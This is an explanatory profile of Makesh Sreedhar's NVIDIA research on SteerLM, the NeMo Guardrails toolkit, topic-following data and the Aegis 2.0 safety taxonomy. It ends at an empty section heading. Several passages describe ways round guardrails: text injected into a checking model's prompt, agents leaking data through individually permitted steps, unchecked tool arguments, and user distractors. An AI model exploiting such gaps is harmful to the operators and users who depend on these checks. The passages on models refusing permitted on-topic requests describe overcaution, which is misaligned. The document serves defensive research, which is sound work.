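# Makesh Narsimhan Sreedhar's work on guardrails and content-safety data at NVIDIA

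## From chatbot research to steerable language models, 2020 to 2023

Makesh Narsimhan Sreedhar is a researcher at NVIDIA who works on keeping language-model applications within rules chosen by their operators. For example, a bank may want its chatbot to discuss accounts but avoid elections, while a games studio may want a villain who insults the player. Since 2020, Sreedhar and his co-authors have worked on several ways to provide this control, from training data that shapes a model's behavior to separate programs that check its messages while it runs.

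His first publications date from his time at Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, and the Université de Montréal. Mila's page *Makesh Narsimhan Sreedhar* lists him as an alumnus but mentions no degree. He then studied for a master's degree at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, where he worked on machine translation and on question answering that links several facts, according to NVIDIA's undated biography, *Makesh Sreedhar*. The biography describes him as an applied scientist in NVIDIA's Dialog Research group, focusing on alignment and guardrails. He was apparently still with the company in October 2026, since he is listed as a contributor to *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a technical report on NVIDIA's own language models.

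The dblp bibliography lists no paper that Makesh Narsimhan Sreedhar wrote alone. He is first author of the work on keeping chatbots on topic (2024) and on guard models that reason (2025), and third author of SteerLM, NeMo Guardrails and the Aegis 2.0 safety dataset. He seems to have given no interviews and written no essays on the subject, so his public views are those he shares with his co-authors in the papers.

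### Training, rails and guard models

Developers first train a language model on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). The resulting model can continue a document but does not reliably answer questions. The usual next step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers collect prompts with good responses and train the model to reproduce those responses. Many then add reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Human annotators compare several responses to the same prompt, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their preferences as a single score. The developers then train the language model to produce responses that score higher.

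Both methods can build constraints into a model. A guardrail, or rail, is a constraint on what a language-model application may accept, say or do. A rail trained into the model's weights is called an embedded rail. A developer writes a programmable rail, and software separate from the model enforces it while the model runs. NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails toolkit is designed for this purpose. Such software often uses a guard model, which classifies user messages or model responses as safe or unsafe. NVIDIA has released several guard models, including one that, according to *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026), lets users supply their own safety criteria.

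Researchers usually grade a guard model by precision, recall and F1. Suppose a batch of messages contains 100 harmful ones, and a guard flags 80 messages, of which 60 are harmful. Precision (P) is the share of flagged messages that are harmful, 60 out of 80, or 0.75. Recall (R) is the share of harmful messages that the guard flags, 60 out of 100, or 0.60. F1 combines them as 2PR/(P+R), or 0.67 in this example. A guard that flagged everything would have perfect recall but, in most real traffic, very low precision, which would lower its F1. F1 doesn't count the harmless messages that a guard correctly lets through.

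### Learning from users' complaints

Sreedhar's first dialogue paper was about how to turn what people tell a chatbot into data that changes its behavior. The paper did not deal with safety, but the problem recurs throughout his later work. In 2019 Braden Hancock and colleagues had built a "self-feeding" chatbot that estimated its user's satisfaction and, when the estimate fell below a threshold, asked for feedback on what it should have said. They then added that feedback to the training data as though it were the correct reply.

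Feedback to a chatbot is seldom worded as a reply the chatbot could have given. *Learning Improvised Chatbots from Adversarial Modifications of Natural Language Feedback* (Sreedhar, Ni and Reddy, 2020) gives examples such as "tell me what your favorite breakfast food is" and "answer the question about having children!" A person can infer from these what the chatbot should have said, but a model trained directly on them learns to give orders to its user.

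No dataset paired feedback with ideal replies, so the three researchers could not train a rewriting model with ordinary supervised learning. They instead used an adversarial setup, in which a generator rewrites the feedback based on the conversation so far and a discriminator learns to distinguish feedback from natural replies. The generator scores better when the discriminator classifies its output as a natural reply. Because this alone would reward any fluent sentence, relevant or not, two further objectives help preserve the meaning. The generator must reproduce a sentence unchanged when no change of style is needed, and it must be able to recover the original after converting a sentence to the other style. The generator learned to drop phrases like "you could have", which the discriminator used to identify feedback.

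Two chatbots had to pick the right reply from 20 candidates in PersonaChat, a set of conversations between crowdworkers. The stronger one chose correctly 69.94% of the time after training on human conversations alone. Adding raw feedback lowered its accuracy to 68.48%, and cleaning the feedback with six hand-written rules raised it only to 68.83%. With the rewritten feedback, the chatbot reached 75.96%. The weaker chatbot improved less, from 49.49% to 51.32%.

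The gain was large even though roughly a quarter of the 200 rewrites that Sreedhar and colleagues checked by hand were wrong. The errors often occurred because the generator had to remove several things at once. For example, given an instruction to reply with either yes or no, it produced "yes or no." The test also involved choosing among ready-made replies, which is easier than writing one, so the result is only weak evidence about chatbots that compose their own.

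At Wisconsin, Sreedhar moved for a while from dialogue to machine translation. In *Local Byte Fusion for Neural Machine Translation*, Sreedhar, Wan and colleagues (2022) built translation models that read raw bytes instead of a fixed vocabulary of word pieces, because such vocabularies tend to split words from less common languages into fragments. Grouping neighboring bytes raised the average translation score by about one point over a plain byte model.

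### SteerLM

By 2023 Sreedhar was at NVIDIA and working on alignment, the effort to make models follow human intentions and values. In *SteerLM*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023) argued that RLHF requires a complicated training setup, and that its reward model combines qualities such as helpfulness, humor and toxicity into a single score, so users cannot change the mix of values in the resulting model. SteerLM scores each quality separately and lets users adjust the scores at run time.

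The method starts from Open Assistant, a public dataset of conversations in which volunteers wrote and rated the assistant's replies. Dong and colleagues kept seven of its attributes (quality, helpfulness, creativity, humor, toxicity, violence and inappropriateness) and converted each rating to a whole number from 0 to 9. They then trained an attribute predictor, a language model that takes a prompt and a response and outputs the scores as text, for example "quality:6,toxicity:0,humor:9".

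In the second step, the predictor scored a further 348,600 conversations from a dataset by the AI company Anthropic that had no attribute ratings. It also rescored the Open Assistant responses, because human raters differ in how strict they are and a single predictor applies the same standard to every response.

Third comes the fine-tuning proper. A fresh copy of the base model sees the prompt *x* and the attribute scores *v*, and learns to produce the response *y* that earned those scores. For each example, training minimizes

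loss = −Σₜ log P(yₜ | v, x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where yₜ is the response's t-th token. This is the ordinary SFT objective with *v* added to the conditions. The addition matters because it makes bad responses useful. Ordinary SFT on a poor answer teaches the model to answer poorly, whereas here the model learns what an answer with a quality score of 2 looks like, and at run time the user requests a 9.

In the last step, the researchers generated responses from the model with the requested quality set to 9, scored them with the predictor, and trained the model again on those responses and their predicted scores.

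When asked "What's a good way to spend a day?", the model gave a long list of activities with humor set between 0 and 3. With humor at 9, it answered "By spending it with you, of course!" The control could be crude. When asked for a joke with humor at 6 or below, the model replied that it didn't know any, though it told one at 9.

### How good were the results?

Dong and colleagues tested SteerLM on the Vicuna benchmark, 80 single-turn prompts that range from general knowledge to coding. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, compared each response with one from ChatGPT 3.5 and scored both from 1 to 10. Because GPT-4's scores depended partly on which response came first, the researchers ran every comparison in both orders, averaged each response's two scores, and added up the averages.

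| Model | Total score | ChatGPT 3.5 in the same comparison | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| SteerLM 43B | 655.75 | 629.25 | 104.2% |
| Guanaco 65B | 646.25 | 631.25 | 102.4% |
| LLaMA 30B RLHF | 612.75 | 650.25 | 94.2% |

The number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters. All of these models are long obsolete, and the figures are now of interest for what they imply about the method. When NVIDIA announced SteerLM, it presented them as proof that robust instruction tuning does not require reinforcement learning, but the table is weak support for that claim. The RLHF model had a different and smaller base model, so the comparison does not isolate the training method. SteerLM's answers were also much longer than ChatGPT's, averaging 1,906 characters to ChatGPT's 1,193, and Dong and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 tends to favor longer answers.

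As a check, twelve volunteers with a university education and some coding background ranked responses without knowing which model had written them. SteerLM again came first, with an Elo rating (a measure borrowed from chess) of 1040, against 981 for ChatGPT 3.5 and 977 for Guanaco. But the 95% intervals overlap heavily, so the lead is modest at best.

An experiment in which the researchers built SteerLM up piece by piece is more persuasive. The same base model, trained on Open Assistant without any attribute scores, reached 79.7% of ChatGPT's total. Adding human scores for how good each training example was raised this to 96.2%, about two thirds of the whole gain to 104.2%. Replacing the human scores with the predictor's added another 4.6 points, while the second round of training on the model's own output added only half a point.

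Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023), with Sreedhar fifth of eleven authors, therefore sought better labels in *HelpSteer*. They collected 37,120 responses that about 200 annotators in the United States had rated for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The team dropped the second training round because it improved results so little. Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, scored 7.54 out of 10 on the MT Bench test after SteerLM training with these labels, while the best version the team trained with RLHF on public data scored 7.21.

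The base model is the same here, which makes the comparison fairer, but the training data still differ. When Wang and colleagues removed the HelpSteer attributes and kept only those from Open Assistant, SteerLM fell to 6.90. Direct preference optimization, a competing method that trains on preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model, scored 6.98 on Open Assistant data. Plain SFT scored 6.29. So conditioning on attributes clearly beat ignoring them, but its advantage over the alternatives probably came more from the new ratings than from the training method.

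NVIDIA kept developing the method for a time. *SteerLM 2.0*, a guide in the documentation of its training toolkit, describes a successor that samples several responses for each requested set of scores and gives more weight in training to those that match the request, according to the predictor. The 2024 follow-up dataset, HelpSteer2, was made for training reward models, the component of RLHF that SteerLM was meant to replace. NVIDIA has returned to reinforcement learning for its recent flagship models. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) describes using it to train on many kinds of task at once. The stages listed for the Nemotron 3.5 Super model in 2026 are SFT, two forms of reinforcement learning (one of them RLHF) and distillation from specialized teacher models, and do not include attribute conditioning.

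### Who gets to set the toxicity?

SteerLM lets users raise the toxicity of responses as well as lower it, and Dong and colleagues measured the effect of this setting. They took 100 conversations from the worst-rated group in Anthropic's collection of attempts to provoke a model into harmful output, and gave the opening message of each to SteerLM 43B. The responses' average score on Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier, was 0.063 with toxicity set to 0, 0.086 at 3, 0.096 at 6 and 0.104 at 9. ChatGPT 3.5 averaged 0.066.

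The average toxicity score rises by nearly two thirds from the lowest setting to the highest, as intended, but it stays close to 0 on a scale from 0 to 1. An abusive user therefore gains little on average, and a developer who picks the lowest setting for safety gets a model about as clean as ChatGPT 3.5. The average can also hide a few very bad responses, and a classifier that looks for toxic language may well miss politely worded help with a crime.

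Dong and colleagues consider toxic output legitimate in some settings, such as dialogue for game characters or red-teaming, where testers provoke bad behavior to find a system's weaknesses. They concede that malicious users might exploit the feature, and propose withholding some attributes from users who cannot show an acceptable reason for needing them. They generally prefer "giving developers explicit control over model's value system" to imposing one that developers cannot change.

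That defense is about developers, while the paper's opening promise is about end users. This difference accounts for most of the problem, because a studio can answer for its decision to set a villain's toxicity to 6, but an anonymous user of a public chatbot can't. The limits on what could be adjusted were also inconsistent in practice. The researchers left hate speech out of their adjustable attributes because they thought it should always be off, yet the sample code in NVIDIA's announcement includes a hate-speech value, set to 0, among those a developer can change.

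SteerLM's training also cannot enforce the proposed restriction, which would keep the toxicity setting away from users. The application places the scores as text in the prompt, just before the response, so whoever assembles the prompt controls them. A developer therefore has to fix the toxicity value in the application's code and stop users from inserting another, which already amounts to a programmable rail.

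## NeMo Guardrails: rules enforced while a model runs, 2023 onward

NeMo Guardrails is NVIDIA's open-source toolkit for programmable rails. It runs between an application's users and its language model, and can block, change or redirect messages between them. Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues (2023) described it in *NeMo Guardrails*, a paper for the EMNLP conference on language processing. Sreedhar is the third of the paper's five authors.

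Rebedea and colleagues argued that developers can't easily change embedded rails after training, and that each new rail requires many human-rated responses. They therefore proposed human-readable rules that developers write themselves and that work with models from different providers.

### From fixed intents to canonical forms

The toolkit borrows its basic method from older dialogue systems. In those systems, a designer writes a fixed list of intents, such as "transfer_money" or "check_balance", and trains a classifier to assign each user message to one of them. The designer then decides what the system does next for each intent. This gives tight control, but every new service needs new labels and examples and more training.

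Sreedhar worked on this problem as an NVIDIA intern while at Wisconsin. In *Prompt Learning for Domain Adaptation in Task-Oriented Dialogue*, Sreedhar and Parisien (2022) replaced the intent label with a canonical form, a short phrase in ordinary language that describes what a message means. For example, "transfer_money" became "transfer money to bank account". A language model generates the phrase instead of choosing it from a list, so it can produce phrases that nobody defined in advance. After learning "buy flight roundtrip tickets", it could label a request for a return bus trip as "buy bus roundtrip tickets".

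The two researchers left the language model's weights unchanged and trained only a small network with 14 million parameters. This network produced 100 vectors to place in front of each user message as a kind of learned instruction. To score the results, they matched each phrase the model wrote to the nearest one on the designer's list.

With a model of 5 billion parameters, this method identified the intent of 95% of messages in familiar domains, compared with 88% for a conventional classifier. In domains left out of training, the model could extend its canonical forms only to subjects close to those it had seen. Accuracy was 78.7% for bus bookings, which resemble flight bookings, 46.7% for hotel reservations, and 2.2% for commands to smart-home devices, which resembled nothing in the training data. Ten examples were enough to raise accuracy on the smart-home commands to 75%.

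Developers also have to word canonical forms carefully, even though the forms look like plain English. When the form for flight searches was "search tickets for flight one way", the model learned to associate the word "ticket" with flights, and its accuracy on bus bookings was 21%. Changing the form to "search for flights one way" raised that accuracy to 78.7%.

### How the toolkit handles a question about politics

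In NeMo Guardrails, developers use canonical forms to write rules in Colang, a language that mixes English with a syntax like that of the programming language Python. A bank could keep its chatbot out of politics with these lines:

```
define user ask about politics
  "Which party should I vote for?"
  "Is the president doing a good job?"

define flow politics
  user ask about politics
  bot inform cannot answer
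```

The first block gives two examples of messages with the canonical form "ask about politics". The second is a flow, a pattern for how the conversation should go. Whenever a user's message has that form, the bot's next step is a reply with the canonical form "inform cannot answer".

Suppose a customer asks, "Is the senator right about taxes?" The runtime, the program that carries out Colang rules, first searches a database for the developer's examples closest in meaning to the message. It puts these examples (five in the paper's sample prompt) into a prompt with general instructions, a sample conversation and the current conversation. The language model then completes the prompt with a canonical form, in this case probably "ask about politics".

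Next, the runtime searches for a flow that begins with this form. It finds the politics flow and reads the next step from it, without calling the language model. If no flow matched, the runtime would prompt the model to generate a next step, with similar flows as a guide. A travel chatbot with a flow for booking bus tickets can generate one for flights this way.

Finally, the model writes a reply that carries out the chosen step, so the customer gets a polite refusal. A developer can also specify the exact wording. In the tutorial *NeMo Guardrails*, from the database company Pinecone, the bot's set answer is "I'm a shopping assistant, I don't like to talk of politics."

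The rule is fixed, but it takes effect only if the model labels the message correctly. If the model had labeled the customer's question "ask about taxes", the politics flow would not have applied and the model would have picked its own next step. *Building Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2024) makes the related criticism that the toolkit's effectiveness depends closely on the search for similar examples. A developer who has read the rule therefore still has to test whether the model applies it to the right messages.

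### Moderation, fact-checking and hallucination

Rebedea and colleagues call rules like this one topical rails. Their other main category is execution rails, which run a Python function at a chosen point in a flow. The toolkit included several execution rails for safety, and in 2023 all of them worked by asking a language model a yes-or-no question.

Two of these handle moderation. The input rail checks whether the user's message would make a model break moderation policies. If the message passes, the application's model writes a response, and the output rail checks whether that response is legal, ethical and harmless. The user sees the response only if it passes. Developers can edit both checks to match their own policies.

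The short, readable rules printed in the paper contain a mistake. The input check returns "False" for a harmless message, but the flow that calls it refuses when it gets "False". The software let nearly all harmless messages through in the researchers' tests, so it can't have behaved this way there, but a developer who copied the listing would have built a chatbot that refused harmless messages.

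The fact-checking rail is for applications that answer from documents. It treats fact-checking as entailment, which means determining whether one text follows from another. A language model receives the source passage and the chatbot's response, and judges whether the passage supports the response. If it doesn't, the application can decline to answer. A response that faithfully repeats an error in the passage will still pass.

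When there is no source document, the hallucination rail samples *n* answers to the same question, using a setting that encourages variety. It then joins *n* − 1 of them and prompts the model to check whether the remaining answer agrees with them. This can expose invented details, which tend to change from one sample to the next, but it can't catch a false claim that the model repeats every time.

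### The 2023 tests

Rebedea and colleagues tested topical rails by turning a set of banking questions into a Colang application and running it on 231 messages covering 77 intents. With all the available examples in the database, OpenAI's text-davinci-003 generated the expected canonical form for 77% of messages and the correct next step for 83%. Llama 2 13B, a smaller open model, scored 76% and 78%. These models, like those in the SteerLM tests, are long obsolete.

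OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo wrote the expected form only 38% of the time, largely because it varied the wording. Its score rose to 73% when the researchers accepted phrases with a similar meaning. The number of examples also made a large difference. The researchers recommend at least three for each canonical form, but text-davinci-003 found the correct next step for only 73% of messages with three examples and 63% with one.

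Even the best setup therefore sent about one message in six to the wrong step. The test messages were ordinary questions from bank customers, and nobody was trying to lead the chatbot away from banking. The results are therefore weak evidence about how well topical rails stop people who try to do so.

For the moderation rails, the researchers used 200 prompts from two Anthropic datasets. Half were harmless requests for help, and half were the attacks that human raters had judged most successful at drawing bad responses from a model.

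| Model and rails | Harmful requests blocked | Helpful requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003, no rails | 24% | 0% |
| text-davinci-003, input rail | 87% | 3% |
| text-davinci-003, both rails | 97% | 5% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo, no rails | 93% | 0% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo, both rails | about 99% | 2% |

The rails made the most difference for text-davinci-003, which had weak embedded rails. This model seems to have been able to recognize most harmful requests when asked about them directly, even though it would otherwise have answered them. For gpt-3.5-turbo, the rails blocked about six more harmful requests out of 100, but also two more harmless ones.

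The attacks were older than the toolkit, so nobody had written them to get past its rails. The input rail pastes the user's message into the checking model's prompt, so an attacker can include text meant to influence the verdict. This test did not measure how often that would work.

The fact-checking test used questions, source passages and correct answers from MS MARCO, a public dataset. The researchers had text-davinci-003 rewrite some of the answers so that they looked similar but the passage no longer supported them. Both OpenAI models were right about 80% of the time on an even mix of supported and unsupported answers, where guessing would score 50%. But gpt-3.5-turbo was better at spotting unsupported answers, and text-davinci-003 at accepting supported ones.

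The hallucination test used only 20 questions, all with a false premise, such as when the undersea city in the Gulf of Mexico was founded. On its own, gpt-3.5-turbo declined to answer or warned that it might be wrong in 65% of cases, and the rail raised this to about 95%. That is a difference of six questions, though the paper's appendix gives the gain as about 25% rather than 30%. Because every question was unanswerable, the test couldn't measure how often the rail casts doubt on a correct answer.

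### Costs and admitted limits

Rebedea and colleagues acknowledge these weaknesses, calling their approach "not a perfect solution." They advise developers to avoid relying on the toolkit alone where possible, especially for safety, and to use programmable rails to supplement embedded ones. They present the sample rails as demonstrations that developers should customize and strengthen. The launch announcement, *Right on Track*, was less careful. In it, Cohen, a co-author of the paper, wrote that the software had all the code, examples and documentation businesses need to make text-generating apps safe.

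The researchers also estimate that the method costs about three times as much as an ordinary reply and takes about three times as long. This is because the runtime calls the language model separately for the canonical form, the next step and the reply, and each call has to wait for the one before it. Moderation and fact-checking require further calls, and the hallucination rail generates several answers to compare.

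Simple checks on messages have since become faster. In NVIDIA's *Measuring the Effectiveness and Performance of AI Guardrails in Generative AI Applications*, the first guardrail adds about half a second to the average response and raises the share of policy violations detected from 75% to 83%. Adding more guardrails brings detection close to 99% with little extra delay. NVIDIA was testing its own product, with a language model as the judge and some checking by hand, but the results suggest the delay is now tolerable for many applications.

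### Can it supervise an agent?

The 2023 toolkit was built for conversation. Many applications are now agents, in which a language model calls tools, such as a database search or email, until it finishes a task. An agent can do harm through a series of steps that each look acceptable. For example, it might read a customer's file and then email a summary to an outside address, both of which it is allowed to do.

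In *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026) object that frameworks such as NeMo Guardrails usually check individual inputs and outputs and don't enforce limits over a long interaction. They worry about gradual failures, such as a mental-health assistant told to recommend professional help that misses signs of risk building up over several turns. They add that many of the checks are learned models that make mistakes, and that stacking them adds delay. *AgentTrust* (2026) makes the narrower criticism that the toolkit's rails for tool calls don't account for sequences of steps or disguised operating-system commands.

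This is a little unfair as a description of the whole toolkit. A Colang flow can cover several turns, and a Python function in an execution rail has access to the entire conversation history. But a flow helps only with sequences that a developer foresaw, and the moderation rails in the 2023 paper check one message at a time. Both critical papers also promote systems of their own. Ramnauth and colleagues propose a second model that monitors the interaction and intervenes when needed, and they concede that it can't provide absolute guarantees either.

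NVIDIA has since extended the toolkit to agents. The October 2025 release, described in NewReleases' *github NVIDIA-NeMo/Guardrails v0.17.0*, added support for tool calls, along with rails on their inputs and outputs. NVIDIA also offers a component for agents built with LangChain, a programming framework. It applies input rails before each model call and output rails after it.

This component has a large gap, which NVIDIA's *Agent Middleware* acknowledges. The rails check only the text of a message, not the arguments of a tool call, so an agent could put a Social Security number in the body of an email without triggering them. Tool results also reach the model unchecked. NVIDIA recommends checking the agent's final reply to the user, but by then the agent may have already sent the email.

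A newer engine, IORails, does check tool calls. It checks that the developer has declared the tool, that the call's arguments fit the declared format, and that each result belongs to a call the model made earlier in the conversation. If any check fails, the engine blocks the request. The checks are quick because they don't use a language model.

These checks cover only form, however. An email tool that expects text as its message will accept any text, and according to NVIDIA's *Tool Calling*, the engine doesn't examine tool results for harmful content. The engine is still experimental, and developers have to switch it on. If they misspell a tool rail's name, the software by default returns to the older engine and runs none of these checks, logging only a warning. The toolkit can now inspect an agent at more points, but the critics' main objection still holds because none of these features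 tests whether a series of permitted actions is harmful as a whole.

### The toolkit in late 2026

NVIDIA released the current version, 0.25.0, on November 19, 2026. The library has 33 built-in rails, according to NVIDIA's *Rail Engine Support*, and developers can add their own. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* divides rails into five kinds by where they act:

| Kind of rail | What it controls |
|---|---|
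| Input | The user's message, before the model receives it |
| Retrieval | Documents that the application fetches for the model |
| Dialog | The course of the conversation, as topical rails did in 2023 |
| Execution | Calls to tools and the results they return |
| Output | The model's response, before the user sees it |

"Execution rail" has become a narrower term because moderation and fact-checking now usually count as input or output rails, the two most common kinds.

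The dialogue flows at the center of the 2023 paper seem to have become less prominent. According to NVIDIA's *Engine Feature Support*, IORails doesn't run them, so an application that uses IORails' tool checks can't also use Colang conversations. In its 2025 *Release Notes*, NVIDIA warned that dialog rails did not support advanced reasoning models. NVIDIA had also expected a redesigned Colang 2.0 to become the default by version 0.11.0, according to NewReleases' *github NVIDIA-NeMo/Guardrails v0.9.0*, but it still listed Colang 1.0 as the default at version 0.21.0. Meanwhile, developers can write a policy in plain language for a model to check messages against, or add a guard model such as NVIDIA's Nemotron Safety Guard.

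Some recent fixes concern basic reliability. Until version 0.24.0, the software could treat a content-safety verdict it could not read as a pass, according to NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for that version. NVIDIA still warns that the built-in rails may not suit a given product, and leaves it to developers to make sure that they do.

Several companies have nonetheless adopted the toolkit. In *NeMo Guardrails* (April 2025), the consultancy Thoughtworks rated it "Trial" and reported significant adoption across its teams. Red Hat includes it in OpenShift AI, a platform for running AI applications, according to the company's *Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails*, and NVIDIA names the telecommunications software company Amdocs as a user. The *nemoguardrails* page on pepy.tech lists about 5.3 million downloads in total and 479,164 in the latest 30 days, but these include automated downloads by software-testing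 systems, so the toolkit probably has far fewer users.

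## Training data for staying on topic and for detecting harm, 2024 to early 2025

Colang gives developers firm control over a conversation, but they have to learn its syntax and supply example messages for each rule. In 2024, Sreedhar and four NVIDIA colleagues tried a simpler method, training the model to keep to a plain-English description of the chatbot's job. The developer writes this description in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's first message.

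In *CantTalkAboutThis*, Sreedhar, Rebedea and colleagues (2024) define topic-following as a model's ability to follow instructions about a conversation's subjects, flow and tone. They argue that writing these rules in natural language is more accessible and intuitive than using a special rule language. Developers can also change the rules without retraining the model, because it is trained to follow rules in general rather than a particular set. The drawback is that no separate program enforces the rules, so the model has to follow them correctly each time.

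Chatbots of the period often failed to stay on topic. One example in the paper is a Chevrolet dealer's chatbot that agreed to sell a car for $1. Public training data taught models to help users and to refuse harmful requests, but seldom to turn down harmless requests outside their assigned task.

### Building CantTalkAboutThis

The researchers generated nearly all of the dataset with language models. They started with nine domains: health, banking, insurance, travel, taxes, law, education, computer troubleshooting and real estate. For each domain, GPT-4 Turbo wrote 60 scenarios, such as closing a bank account. Software flagged pairs of scenarios with similar wording or meaning, and the researchers discarded those they judged too similar.

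GPT-4 Turbo then wrote a system prompt for each scenario. On average, a prompt has five or six instructions about the flow of the conversation, two or three about tone, two or three about permitted subjects, and one about a forbidden subject. A model given such a prompt must therefore infer most of what is off-limits from the description of its job.

The team then generated two dialogues per scenario, 1,080 in all, averaging about 20 turns each. They tried having two models play the user and the chatbot, but a single model writing the whole dialogue at once did about as well.

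A model also wrote five distractors for each dialogue and chose where to insert them. Distractors are user turns meant to lead the chatbot away from its assigned task. In the training data, the chatbot answers every distractor with "I am sorry! I can only answer questions related to the scenario."

The dataset has two main versions. OpenAI's terms prohibit commercial use of models trained on the GPT-4 version, so the team made another with Mixtral, an open model from the French company Mistral. Mixtral often wrote on-topic questions when it was supposed to write distractors, and the researchers removed many of these with a filter model. They had trained the filter on GPT-4's distractors, so the version meant for commercial use still depends partly on OpenAI's model.

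### Book recommendations and beaches

Suppose a chatbot that books flights has just confirmed a trip to Miami. If the user then asks for a book recommendation, the abrupt change of topic is easy to spot. A question about the best beaches near Miami follows naturally from the conversation but is still outside the chatbot's job.

Most of the synthetic distractors are abrupt. In the test set, about two thirds of them broke the rule about permitted subjects, compared with a third of the distractors that people wrote. The human distractors more often broke rules about flow, tone or forbidden subjects, and they were closer in meaning to the chatbot's previous message. Instructions in the generation prompt to avoid questions about the topic of the conversation probably explain much of this difference.

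Subtle distractors are harder to detect and to label. In the scenario about closing a bank account, one expert wrote a distractor asking how many transactions were pending. A bank might well consider that relevant, because pending payments can hold up a closure. Sreedhar and colleagues acknowledge that such judgments can be highly subjective.

### The test on human-written distractors

The researchers kept the banking dialogues out of the training data and used them for testing. Two experts in dialogue systems wrote five new distractors for each of 20 banking dialogues. The fine-tuned models in the table are an 8B model based on Llama 3 and NVIDIA's 43B model.

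| Model | Distractors caught | Distractor F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 16% | 0.278 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 38% | 0.535 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 53% | 0.675 |
| 43B, fine-tuned on GPT-4 version | 75% | 0.840 |
| 43B, fine-tuned on Mixtral version | 95% | 0.870 |
| 8B, fine-tuned on Mixtral version | 81% | 0.885 |

These results are from 2024, and all the models are now obsolete. But fine-tuning had a large effect, and the 8B model still answered 99.5% of on-topic messages. With only 20 dialogues from one domain, the differences among the fine-tuned models mean little. Even the 43B model trained on GPT-4's distractors fell from an F1 of 0.993 on synthetic distractors to 0.840 on human ones.

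The scoring may have favored the fine-tuned models because it relied on set phrases they had learned to use, such as "I am sorry" and "related to the scenario". A chatbot that tactfully changed the subject could count as having failed. But this probably isn't the main reason for the gap, since GPT-4 Turbo's F1 rose only to 0.727 when the researchers had it reason step by step about whether the user's last message respected the scenario.

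The 43B model was also more likely to engage with distractors later in a conversation. Before fine-tuning, it engaged with 22% of them at the first turn and 86% at the ninth. After fine-tuning, those rates fell to 0% and 2%. However, this test used synthetic distractors, which the fine-tuned model rarely missed in general.

The topic-following training also improved the 43B model's content moderation, though none of the data was about safety. Sreedhar and colleagues gave the fine-tuned model the written safety rules of Llama Guard, Meta's guard model, and had it classify real user messages from the ToxicChat dataset. Its F1 score was 0.54, up from 0.47 before fine-tuning and about level with Llama Guard's 0.55. In another test, it identified 97 of 100 dangerous prompts. That result is less impressive because the model identified 93 before fine-tuning and the test included no harmless prompts.

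### Later work on keeping models in scope

IBM researchers Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2026) studied the same problem separately in *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*. They compared several ways of limiting a model to chosen tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive. They found that a system prompt alone was not enough, and that fine-tuning worked best when the training data included many kinds of irrelevant requests.

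Fine-tuning on data with too little variety could make a model worse at rejecting irrelevant requests. Yunis and colleagues trained a 7B model to accept six kinds of language task and to reject math and programming. It rejected 95% of math and programming requests, but only 28% of other irrelevant requests, down from 42% with just a system prompt. Circuit Breakers, a method that alters the model's internal representations of unwanted requests, raised the rejection rate for these other requests to 79%, but it was difficult to tune. These results support Sreedhar and colleagues' suggestion to add subtle, human-written distractors to CantTalkAboutThis.

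It is also easy to make a model refuse too much. *EnSToM* (Suh, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 2 7B on CantTalkAboutThis. With only a prompt, the model refused 28% of distractors and answered 94% of on-topic messages. Adding a "steering vector", a fixed push toward refusal, to the model's internal activations raised refusals of distractors to 80% but lowered answers to on-topic messages to 70%. Varying the strength of the push according to the model's uncertainty gave a better balance, with the model refusing 71% of distractors and answering 90% of on-topic messages.

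Larger models have become much better at refusing requests that are obviously off-topic. In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) gave models 21 narrow jobs and asked them exam questions on unrelated subjects. GPT-5 refused 98% of the questions and Claude Opus 4.1 refused 95%, while Llama 3.1 8B refused only 25%. Many models did far worse when the researchers disguised the questions as part of the job. Training on data like CantTalkAboutThis therefore now seems most useful for small models and for requests that are less obviously off-topic.

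### The Aegis 2.0 taxonomy

Sreedhar was also one of three equal lead authors, with Shaona Ghosh and Prasoon Varshney, of *AEGIS2.0* (2025), which introduced a dataset for training guard models. The team wanted data that companies could use commercially and that had human labels for the type of harm, because most existing training sets lacked one or the other. GPT-4 had generated 85% of the training data in the popular WildGuardMix dataset, which restricts its commercial use. Aegis 2.0 extends *AEGIS* (2024), in which Ghosh, Varshney, Galinkin and Parisien presented about 26,000 exchanges between people and language models for human labeling, along with guard models trained on some of them.

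A guard model needs a safety taxonomy, a list of defined harm categories, if an application is to tell users why it blocked a message. Aegis 2.0 has two levels:

| Level | Categories |
|---|---|
| Core (12) | Hate; sexual content; sexual content involving minors; violence; suicide and self-harm; threats; harassment; profanity; guns and illegal weapons; controlled substances; criminal planning or confessions; privacy |
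| Fine-grained (9) | Illegal activity; immoral or unethical content; unauthorized advice; politics, misinformation and conspiracy; fraud and deception; copyright and plagiarism; high-risk government decisions; malware; manipulation |

The fine-grained categories came from the label "Other". Annotators chose it when content was unsafe but fit none of the core categories, and then either picked from a list of further risks or described the harm in their own words. The researchers later grouped these descriptions into the nine categories. Only manipulation was clearly new, since the first Aegis taxonomy already had close equivalents of the other eight, though Ghosh and colleagues present the process as a way to discover new hazards.

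Annotators could also mark ambiguous content "Needs Caution". One example in the instructions is "Off-course you want to hurt me!", which could be a joke, an accusation or a line from a story. A developer can count such content as safe or unsafe. A games company, for example, might accept dark humor that a business product should block. The choice affects 3,840 of the 29,048 samples labeled by people, or 13%, which had "Needs Caution" as their majority label. Ghosh and colleagues counted these samples as safe in all their experiments and left counting them as unsafe for future work.

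### Labels from people and from a jury of models

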